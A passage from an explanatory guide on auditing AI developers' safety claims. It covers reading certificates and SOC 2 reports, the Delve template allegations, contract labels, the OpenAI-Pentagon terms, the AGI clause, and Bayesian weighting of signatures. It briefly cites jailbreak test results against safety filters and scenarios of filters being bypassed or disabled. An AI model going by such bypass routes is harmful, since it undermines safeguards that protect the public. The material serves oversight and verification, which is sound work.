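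AI also lacks a long record of failures. Aviation regulators can compare a design's predicted failures with decades of flights and published accident investigations, while California's system for reporting serious AI incidents dates only from January 2026. Testing can't quickly make up for this. If a filter blocks 3,000 out of 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand attempts, but only against attacks of the same kind. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt, and they will try other kinds of attack when the first ones fail.

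AI systems also change faster than dams or airliners. Brundage and colleagues say an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

| Feature | Where it works now | Does it transfer to AI developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of representations from named executives | Financial audit | Yes, at once; it adds to testing and never replaces it |
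| No clean opinion if managers block a necessary test | Financial audit | Yes, if the auditor is willing to lose the client |
| Inspection of the auditors' own files | Financial audit | Not yet; it needs a body with legal access to those files |
| Protected staff who make findings for a regulator | Aircraft certification | In part; developers can protect their testers, but no regulator delegates findings to them |
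| Structured argument with open hazards listed | Nuclear plants, military aircraft | Yes, though AI has less evidence to put in it |
| Unannounced checks on the actual product | Medical devices | In part; auditors can test public models without notice, but internal models need the developer's cooperation |
| Separate conclusions on correctness and completeness | Nuclear safeguards | Yes, as a way to word the opinion |
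| Accounting for every gram of material | Nuclear safeguards | No; someone can copy a model without leaving a shortage |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements | Gujarat pollution audits | In principle; someone must run the pool, and a second team needs the same access |
| Agreed pass mark | Aircraft, pollution limits | No; the auditor must state the criteria each time and say who chose them |
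| Long record of failures | Aviation, nuclear power | No; estimates of rare failures stay uncertain |
| Conclusions that stay valid for years | Nuclear plants, dams | No; the opinion must name the model version and say what would end its validity |

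## Reading a certificate

Many AI developers keep a trust page, a public web page that lists their security measures and displays badges for the certificates and reports they hold. The four that matter most here are ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security; ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI; SOC 2, which covers controls over customers' data; and AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as issuing refunds. Readers can learn very little from a badge, so the first step is to get the document behind it.

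### Seven questions, in order

A bad answer to an early question can make the rest of the document irrelevant, so the order saves time.

1. Who issued it? The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but certifies nobody, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another firm. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report.
2. Who accredited the issuer? If nobody did, the certificate is worth only as much as the issuer's own reputation.
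3. Which legal entity and which systems does it cover? A certificate for a developer's London office may leave out the American subsidiary that trains the models.
4. Which criteria did the issuer use? A SOC 2 report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many address security alone.
5. Which period does it cover? A report on January to June doesn't reach a product that the developer launched in August.
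6. Which exceptions did the issuer find? An exception is a case where a control failed its test, such as a former employee whose account still worked.
7. Which suppliers did the issuer leave out? A chatbot company may rent its computers from one firm and its model from another. A SOC 2 report can "carve out" both, which means that the auditor didn't test their controls.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses the firms that audit and certify developers. It examines a firm's competence and impartiality, watches some of its audits, and accredits it for particular standards. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't extend to ISO/IEC 42001, so a reader should check the accreditation body's website to confirm that the certifier is accredited for the exact standard on the certificate.

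SOC 2 has a different chain. State boards license CPA firms, and accountants from other firms periodically inspect a sample of their work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which also wrote the SOC 2 criteria, runs this "peer review" programme. Neither chain guarantees a good audit. Even the certifier in the breast-implant fraud had official approval.

### What each document supports

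ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to identify its information-security risks, choose controls to reduce them, and keep reviewing both. The organisation lists its chosen controls in a "statement of applicability", along with its reasons for leaving out any standard controls. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year. A reader should ask for the statement of applicability, because the certificate is often only one page long.

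ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, and check whether its process works. The organisation sets many of its own objectives, so two certified developers can differ widely on what risk is acceptable.

SOC 2 is an attestation report, not a certificate, according to the Journal of Accountancy's April 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. In the report, a CPA firm gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. A Type I report describes controls and their design on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often three to twelve months. The full report is for customers and others who know the system well enough to understand it, so the public usually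 sees only the badge.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) sets out who should write each part of a SOC 2 report. The auditor writes the opinion at the front. The company's managers then sign an assertion that their account is accurate, and the company describes its own systems. A list of controls follows, usually the company's, with the auditor's tests and results beside each control. The company may add further information at the end. A reader who quotes a reassuring sentence from the system description is therefore quoting the company, even though the auditor's name is on the cover.

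AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), differs from the other three because it involves technical testing of the AI agent itself. Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer it jointly with SOC 2, with new tests every quarter. These tests come closer to evidence about the agent's behaviour than anything in the ISO certificates. But a developer can replace the underlying model the day after a test, and the next test may be almost three months away.

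| Document | A claim it supports | A claim readers may wrongly take it to support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The developer manages security risks to the named systems through a documented process | Nobody can steal the model's weights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer has a working procedure for assessing AI risks and people responsible for it | The model is safe to release |
| SOC 2 Type I | The listed controls were in place and suitably designed on one date | The controls worked all year |
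| SOC 2 Type II | The listed controls operated during the period, apart from the exceptions noted | The chatbot refuses dangerous requests |
| AIUC-1 | The agent went through a defined set of tests in the latest round | The agent will behave safely in any customer's systems |

### A sound process and an unsafe model

Both ISO standards in the table are management-system standards, like the one behind the chatbot developer's certificate in the invented example. The assessor therefore checks the developer's process and does not set a pass mark for the product.

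Suppose a developer has a written rule that staff must test its biological-weapons filter before each release, record the result, and get a senior manager to accept any remaining risk. The filter blocks 60% of dangerous requests. Staff record the figure, the manager accepts the risk, and they schedule improvements for next year. An assessor who samples the records could find that everyone followed the rule, and the certificate would be truthful even though the filter lets through 40% of dangerous requests.

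If the assessor did the job properly, the certificate means that the developer tested the filter and kept the results, and that a specific person accepted the risk. There should therefore be a record that an auditor can ask for.

Two real documents show the same gap. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. The announcement described policies, testing and monitoring, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities. A few weeks later Anthropic's researchers made a much more specific claim about filters they called constitutional classifiers. They reported that, in a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

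The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a procedure for testing its AI systems. It neither supports nor undermines the 4.4% figure, which Anthropic's own staff measured on one model with attacks they had generated. To rely on that figure, an auditor would need the test set, the logs and proof that the filters in use today are the ones that were tested. The auditor should also ask for the certificate's scope statement and statement of applicability, since a company's announcement can't show which entities and systems the assessor looked at.

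### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that the issuer did the work. In March 2026, former customers of the start-up Delve alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports came from a template.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar examinations. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023. Investors later put in $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). Delve's customers included AI companies such as Lovable and Cluely.

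In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a company spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports was open to the public. Kaushik wrote to them that human error had exposed the document and that their audit reports remained valid. Some customers weren't satisfied, so they compared notes, analysed the leaked files and published the results in March under the name DeepDelver.

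The leak held 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, mostly or entirely drafts. DeepDelver searched the reports for a stock sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. Chio summarised this as 493 nearly identical reports, but a search for single sentences cannot establish that. The wider allegation rests on side-by-side comparisons of the documents. According to DeepDelver, customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and nearly everything else came from a template that Delve revised from time to time.

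The auditors' test results are more worrying than the shared descriptions. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and all of these said that the auditor couldn't test the control for security incidents because the company had reported none. The same word was missing from that sentence in every report. All 259 also said that no customer had left during the period and that people's roles had not changed significantly. For the control requiring cybersecurity insurance, all 259 gave a conclusion about cyber incidents instead.

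DeepDelver concedes that a run of companies without incidents is possible. If each company had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during its period, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. The line about customers is much harder to explain. Even if nine companies in ten normally kept every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

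DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion, although the customer hadn't signed or filled in the description of its system. If that is right, somebody wrote the conclusion before the auditor could have known what the system was. The post compares drafts with final reports for some companies, and says that the payments company Ziina's final report differed from its draft only in having the auditor's digital signature.

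Other allegations concern the evidence that customers gave to auditors. DeepDelver describes ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents that a customer could accept with a click. Before its author's company had done any work, it had a full trust page that listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired hackers) and data-recovery exercises that never took place. The author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when software gave false answers to a customer's questionnaire. This conduct raises doubts about the author's reliability, though admitting it went against the author's own interest.

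The post also alleges that most of Delve's customers used two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which operated from India behind American mailing addresses and signed whatever Delve sent them. An auditor's location is a poor guide to the quality of its work. It matters far more whether the signing firm had a valid licence and whether it examined any evidence, and the leaked drafts can't settle whether it examined any.

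### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that doesn't issue audit reports. According to Delve, customers choose their own auditor or one from its network, and independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also said that overlap between reports is normal because companies adopt the same widely accepted controls, that auditors supplied the report templates, and that its sample minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit.

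Part of this defence is reasonable, since two companies that both require strong passwords will describe the control in similar words. But in Delve's own account the draft report comes before the auditor's tests, so both sides agree that a draft existed early. They disagree about whether it already contained test results and whether the auditor then did any testing. Delve doesn't explain in its response why a draft with a blank company description would contain test results. The auditors' working papers could settle this if they show which evidence each auditor examined and when.

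Delve's tone changed in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied the spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign based partly on fabricated claims. That may be true, but the spreadsheet could still be accurate, and Kaushik described it as Delve's own.

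According to The Tech (2026), Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". On 21 May, Chio still called the allegations unproven. Neither an investor's decision to drop a company nor a company's offer to repeat its customers' audits is a finding of fraud.

In February 2026, a month before the allegations, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, on high-volume firms whose reports differed only in the client's logo. Schellman competes with such firms, but the AICPA later raised the same concern. In a May alert, it told peer reviewers that reviewing one file often isn't enough to reveal the problem, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who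 see warning signs may compare several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't tailor them to each client, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

The alert weakens the general argument that standardisation explains everything. Companies can share controls, but an auditor still has to fit the tests to each company. The alert doesn't name Delve or judge Delve's auditors.

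### Checks from the outside

A customer or an outside auditor can't open the CPA firm's files, but can still check a good deal:

- Look up the signing firm in the state board's public register and ask for its latest peer review report. The name and licence number should match. DeepDelver found a draft with one firm's cover and another firm's number.
- Put the report beside others from the same firm. Similar controls are no cause for alarm, but identical sample sizes, results and typing errors are.
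- Match each claim in the system description to a test. If the description mentions yearly recovery exercises and no test covers them, the auditor hasn't confirmed that they happen.
- Compare the "could not be tested" lines with public facts. A company that announced a new security chief in May shouldn't have a report saying that no key roles changed between April and June.
- Look at the dates. An archived copy of the trust page may show that the company claimed a finished audit before the test period ended.
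- Ask about the price and the timetable. DeepDelver's author says that Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. A low price proves nothing on its own, but it should prompt a question about how many hours the auditor worked.
- Ask for one underlying document, such as the penetration test report. According to the same author, requests like this stalled several of the company's sales because it had no such report to send.
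- Contact the audit firm through the details in the state register, not those in the report, and ask whether it issued the document.

The leaked report on Duos Edge, a data-centre company owned by the listed firm Duos Technologies, shows what the matching exercise can reveal. Duos Edge had replaced the stock description with a more detailed one of its own. According to both that description and the managers' signed assertion, the examination covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy from 1 April to 30 September 2025. According to DeepDelver, the tests covered only security. A customer worried about personal data could have seen "privacy" in the assertion and relied on work that the report doesn't contain. A reader can find this mismatch without technical knowledge by comparing two parts of the report.

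These checks work best against carelessness. A forger who varied the wording, invented a few plausible exceptions and used a genuine firm's name would pass most of them, though perhaps not the call to the audit firm. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests matching the effort to the supplier's risk. For a chatbot that drafts marketing copy, checking the register and the scope may be enough, but a hospital that sends patient records to an AI developer should do every check.

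### The case for keeping certificates

Some of these documents may be false, but that isn't a good reason to discard them all. The same Mondaq article says the alleged practices probably aren't the norm, though nobody can tell how common they are. A doubtful report also doesn't show that the controls it describes are missing. Scape, a Delve customer, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. Only Scape vouches for that, but it could easily be true, since a company can encrypt its data properly and still buy a worthless report.

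Certificates are most useful for routine security controls, where good practice is well understood and the evidence is easy to sample. An auditor can check whether a developer closes former employees' accounts, reviews who has access to its servers, installs security updates and tests its backups. For each control, the auditor might sample 25 cases from the past six months and count the failures. The certificate saves customers from each repeating this work, and saves the developer's engineers from answering a separate questionnaire for every customer.

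These controls matter for AI safety too. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and one way to steal them is through a former employee's account that is still active. A Type II report that covers the systems storing the weights is therefore evidence about one part of the risk. Many developers would have to widen their report's scope to provide this evidence, because a SOC 2 report on a customer-facing product needn't include the research systems where staff train and store new models.

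Exceptions can make a report more credible. A report that lists three late access reviews, gives the sample size and includes the managers' plan to fix the problem shows that the auditor checked. Journal of Accountancy quotes Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, as saying that companies don't want findings but can use them to improve their controls. Readers who reject every supplier with an exception give those suppliers a reason to look for a less thorough auditor.

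An auditor who has a genuine, well-scoped Type II report can reasonably do less testing of passwords, backups and staff accounts, and spend the time on what the report leaves out. For the invented chatbot developer, the report leaves out the biological-weapons filter, so the auditor should still ask for the filter's logs on the first day, whatever certifications the developer displays on its trust page.

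## Reading contract terms and the labels they use

The hospital in the invented example has a contract with the chatbot developer as well as the developer's certificates. Unlike a certificate, a contract can oblige the developer to do something. But the obligation is often hard to identify because contracts are full of reassuring names such as "human oversight", "zero data retention" and "independent" reviewer. These names, or contract labels, help an auditor find the clauses that matter, but any duty is in the clauses themselves.

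### From a label to a duty

Suppose the hospital's contract has the heading "Human oversight of medication advice". An auditor can ask five questions to find out how far the terms under it support that description.

1. How do the parties define the label? Without a definition, "human oversight" could mean a pharmacist who reads every answer or an engineer who glances at a chart on Fridays.
2. What must somebody do? "A pharmacist shall approve each answer about dosage before the patient sees it" creates a duty. "Supplier is committed to human oversight" doesn't.
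3. Who measures whether they did it? If the developer counts its own approvals, the hospital is relying on the developer's word again.
4. Who may inspect? The right to a monthly summary is much weaker than the right to see the approval records.
5. What follows a breach? If the hospital pays $20,000 a month and gets 5% back for a month without oversight, the developer loses $1,000, which is far less than it would pay a pharmacist.

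The answers may not be in the signed contract itself, because many contracts incorporate a policy on the developer's website. If the developer can edit that policy without asking the hospital, it can change the duty too. An auditor should save a dated copy of the policy.

### Substance over form

Under the principle of substance over form, accountants judge an arrangement by its real effect, whatever the parties call it. If a company "sells" a machine for $1 million on 30 December and has agreed to buy it back for $1.01 million on 5 January, it has borrowed money for a week. Calling this a sale makes the year-end accounts look better by leaving out money the company still owes.

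The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American audit standard on fraud, applies this thinking to large or unusual transactions. The auditor reads the underlying documents and compares them with the managers' stated reason for the deal. Warning signs include a needlessly complicated structure, a deal that the parties unwind shortly after the reporting period ends, and managers who care more about how to account for a deal than about what it achieves. The auditor also asks whether the other party could afford its side of the deal.

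These tests apply to AI contracts with little change. Suppose one pharmacist approves 3,000 chatbot answers in an eight-hour shift. That leaves less than ten seconds for each, so the hospital has human oversight in form but very little in substance. If the developer hired the pharmacist a week before the audit and plans to end the arrangement a week after it, the auditor should treat the hire like the machine that came back in January.

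### Side agreements

A side agreement is an undisclosed term, written or spoken, that changes a contract's effect. Suppose the hospital's contract requires the biological-weapons filter, but a salesperson has agreed by phone to switch it off for the toxicology department because staff there were frustrated by blocked questions. An auditor who read only the signed contract would wrongly conclude that the filter covers the whole hospital.

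Financial auditors look for side agreements by asking the customer. The PCAOB gave the reason in an earlier version of its fraud standard: the right accounting often depends on such terms. PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets out the procedure, which is called confirmation. Adapted to the hospital, it goes like this:

1. The auditor picks someone at the hospital who knows the terms, and considers whether that person has any reason to give a misleading answer.
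2. The auditor writes the request. It can state the terms and ask the hospital to agree, or leave blanks for the hospital to fill in. Blanks may produce more reliable evidence, though fewer people reply. A good one here would be "List every written or spoken agreement that affects the filter on your account."
3. The auditor sends the request and receives the answer directly. If the hospital replies to the developer by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again.
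4. The auditor checks the reply for signs that someone has intercepted or altered it, such as an unfamiliar email address or a missing signature.
5. If no written reply comes, the auditor follows up and then looks elsewhere, for example at the signed contract and its amendments or at what other people involved in the deal know. A spoken answer alone counts as no reply.

Asking the hospital to respond only if it disagrees provides much weaker evidence, because silence may mean that nobody opened the letter. The standard tells auditors to consider confirming the terms of complex or unusual deals that carry a significant risk, including any side agreements they have reason to suspect exist, but it doesn't require them to confirm every contract.

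Confirmation works poorly when both parties want to keep the arrangement secret. The toxicologists asked for the filter to be off and may not volunteer that. The auditor could search the salesperson's email or, more simply, send a test request from the toxicology department's account to see whether it is blocked.

### "Zero data retention"

A hospital that sends patient records to an AI developer will want to know how long the developer keeps them. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement called zero data retention. The terms described here come from its developer documentation in 2025.

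By default, OpenAI kept the text that customers' software sent to its models, and the models' answers, for up to 30 days in logs that it used to look for abuse. It could keep them longer if the law required it. Customers with zero data retention, who needed OpenAI's approval, had an exemption: OpenAI left their content out of those logs. There were exceptions, though:

- Some features fell outside the arrangement because they work by storing data. If a customer uploaded a file for a model to search, OpenAI kept the file until the customer deleted it.
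- OpenAI scanned images for child sexual abuse material and kept any that its software flagged, so that a person could review them.
- If the model passed information to another company's tool, that company's retention rules applied.

A more accurate label would have been "No routine logging of your content, on the features that qualify." These exceptions are defensible, and a customer could have found them in the documentation. But a hospital manager who had seen only the label in a sales presentation might have uploaded patient files and assumed they would not be kept.

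A customer can't see OpenAI's storage, so it depends on OpenAI, or an auditor OpenAI lets in, to check that data has been deleted. A SOC 2 report that covers confidentiality might include a test of deletion, and the customer should look for one.

Deleting the logs also limits what safety auditors can check. If the developer keeps none of a customer's requests, nobody can later count how many dangerous ones got past the filter. The auditor has to run new tests instead, and should record that the examination did not cover those customers' past use.

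### OpenAI and the Department of War

In late February 2026, the US government cut ties with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for the classified networks of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees about both uses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, observers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than those the department had just refused to give Anthropic.

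OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the company's summary of its limits, which it calls red lines, and some of the contract language, so a reader can compare them.

| Subject | OpenAI's summary | The published clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons | The system won't "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
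| Other high-stakes decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | The system won't take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of them |

The department may otherwise use the system "for all lawful purposes". It already had to obey the law, so this wording adds little restraint, although it gives OpenAI the right to end the contract over an unlawful use.

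The weapons clause is narrower than the summary because it depends on other rules. It cites a January 2023 directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Where no rule requires human control, the published clause prohibits nothing. OpenAI's main answer is that it supplies the model only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is a real obstacle, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

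The March amendment improved the surveillance terms. American agencies can lawfully buy some personal data, such as location records, that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain, so a ban on unlawful surveillance could have allowed these purchases. The new language explicitly covers commercially acquired data. But it bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which leaves room for argument about whether it covers information on Americans that the department collects while watching someone else.

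Two of OpenAI's assurances go beyond the clauses it published. OpenAI says the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency won't use its services without a new agreement, but the amendment it quotes doesn't mention those agencies. It also says the contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later changes them. In the published text, only the weapons directive has a date, and the clauses refer elsewhere to "applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law as it stands at any given time. Both assurances may rest on unpublished clauses, which an auditor should ask to see.

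OpenAI does the measuring itself. It runs the filters and has security-cleared staff working alongside the department, which it says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. "Independently" here means independently of the customer, since the published terms give no outside party a right to inspect. If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but it would then lose the customer and the revenue.

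News outlets reported in early March that Altman had told staff that OpenAI didn't get to make operational decisions about how the department used its technology. This is compatible with the published terms, under which OpenAI decides what its filters block and the department decides which lawful missions to use the system for. An employee who had read only the red lines might have expected the company to have more say.

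### What an outsider could check

In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract itself. The news site asked OpenAI for specific contract language and got no reply. Outsiders could confirm which sentences OpenAI had published and when, but not whether the signed contract contained them or what else it contained.

The Intercept later obtained a contract document by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that it called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline a request. OpenAI relies on its filters and its models' refusals to enforce the red lines, so a duty to minimize refusals would weaken that enforcement even if every clause on surveillance and weapons stayed the same.

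According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase. A department representative said that no active contract contains the phrase. But a Pentagon lawyer had first confirmed the document and later withdrew the confirmation. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* adds that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that nothing on the document marked it as a draft.

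Like a financial auditor, The Intercept had asked the other party for the terms, and it got two contradictory answers. Under the PCAOB's confirmation standard, an auditor who can't tell whether a reply is reliable has to look for other evidence, and the obvious source here is the signed contract. The public can't use it to settle the matter, because OpenAI hasn't published the whole contract and the government blacked out large parts of a later, expanded version. OpenAI may well be right, since an agency can release the wrong file by mistake, and someone with access to the signed copy could find out in minutes.

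OpenAI still describes its terms in the broader language. In a statement of principles on 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says that its defence contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The statement omits the condition about human control. An auditor asked to confirm this claim should test it against the signed clauses. It overstates what the department has promised in the published ones.

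### Who decides what counts as "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and for years some of its rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on how AGI was defined, which researchers still argue about.

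Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Nobody can measure that without first deciding which work counts and how well the system must do it. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, The Information reported that a later agreement also required the system to be capable of earning early investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion. An accountant could try to calculate whether a system meets that financial test, but the result would have little to do with intelligence and nothing to do with safety.

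The companies also changed who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide this, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI. This was an improvement on paper, since OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own word. But The Decoder noted that the companies had named no panel members and published no criteria. Readers also didn't know who would choose and pay the experts, so they couldn't tell what "independent" meant.

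| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 contract | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The same, plus the capacity to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | As before |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
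| April 2026 | None in the announcement | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing |

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the October terms still applied. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April replaced those terms. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but the payments are now capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

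The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead. This was reasonable, but the phrase covers only the revenue payments, and the announcement doesn't address Microsoft's access to research methods. Better evidence came in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which quotes the remark from Axios, notes that he also welcomed them to the "AGI era" at the same briefing. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's rights at risk. By September, OpenAI could use the word without that risk, so an auditor should give the word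 less weight.

Microsoft (2026) announced the April terms on the same day and in nearly the same words, which shows that both companies stand behind the announcement. The matching announcements are weaker evidence than a reply to an auditor's blank form, because the companies evidently agreed on the text beforehand and could leave out the same things.

The old clause's published terms mostly allocated money and licences. None of them required OpenAI to stop or test anything on reaching AGI, so the clause should not be read as a safety measure. The October announcement said that Microsoft's rights would extend to later models "with appropriate safety guardrails", but not what those guardrails were or who would judge them.

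### What a contract proves

A signed contract proves that a promise exists and shows who made it and who can enforce it. If the developer switches off the filter, the hospital can sue, but a patient ordinarily can't, because the patient isn't a party to the contract. Similarly, an American whose data the Department of War analyses ordinarily can't enforce OpenAI's red lines. Only OpenAI can hold the department to them, and it may have commercial reasons not to.

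An insurer is more likely to enforce contract terms, because doing so saves it money. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for insurance against cyberattacks. Travelers asked about multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The company's chief executive signed a statement that it required this authentication for remote access and for administrators' access to its systems. The policy began in April, and in May attackers broke in through a server and used ransomware.

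Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. The insurer alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, and said it would not have issued the policy if it had known this. In August the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

Illinois law allows an insurer to rescind a policy over a false statement that materially affected its decision, even if the applicant made the mistake innocently. This is stricter than California's ban on false statements by AI developers, which excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The Illinois rule gives executives a strong reason to check a statement before they sign it, so an auditor can reasonably give the statement more weight when the signer's own insurance depends on it.

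Even so, Travelers appears to have learned how the servers were set up only after the attack. An auditor with the same form could have asked to see the login settings for each system listed on it, which might have taken an afternoon for a company of that size.

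## Putting a number on the weight of a signature

A signature on a safety claim is some evidence that the claim is true, because some people won't sign what they know to be false. The more people who would sign anyway, the weaker that evidence is. An auditor can estimate its strength with a short calculation, and can use two more to decide how hard to test and how many records to check. The inputs in these calculations are illustrative.

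### Belief before and after a signature

Suppose an auditor considers 100 claims like the chatbot developer's claim that its filter works, and expects 80 of them to be true. Statisticians call this starting belief of 0.80 the prior. Suppose also that developers sign 95% of their true claims and 60% of their false ones, because some managers don't check and others sign regardless.

1. Of the 80 true claims, developers sign 0.95 × 80 = 76.
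2. Of the 20 false claims, they sign 0.60 × 20 = 12.
3. That makes 76 + 12 = 88 signed claims.
4. The chance that a signed claim is true is 76 ÷ 88, or about 0.86.

So the signature raises the auditor's belief from 0.80 to 0.86. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form (with the bar meaning "given that") is:

*P(true | signed) = P(signed | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(signed | true) × P(true) + P(signed | false) × P(false)]*

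Now suppose the auditor tests the filter instead, with a test that 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones would pass. Then 76 true claims and 2 false ones pass, and belief rises to 76 ÷ 78, or about 0.97. The rate for true claims is the same in both cases, so the difference in belief comes entirely from the rate for false ones. To judge how strong a document is as evidence, an auditor should therefore ask what would have stopped a careless or dishonest developer from getting it.

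If developers sign false claims as readily as true ones, they sign 76 true claims and 19 false ones. Exactly 80% of the signed claims are then true, the same share as among all claims, so a signature is no evidence that a claim is true, however senior the signer.

A refusal to sign can be much more informative than a signature. With the original inputs, developers decline to sign 4 true claims and 8 false ones, so the auditor's belief in an unsigned claim falls to 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. Auditors therefore have a good reason to ask for signatures even if most of them carry little weight.

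The result also depends on the prior:

| Belief beforehand | After a signature that 60% of false claims get | After a signature that 95% of false claims get | After a test that 10% of false claims pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

An auditor might base the prior on how the developer's earlier claims turned out, or on how often similar safeguards have failed. There is little data of either kind for AI, so it is wise to try several priors and check whether the conclusion changes.

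### A second signature on the same evidence

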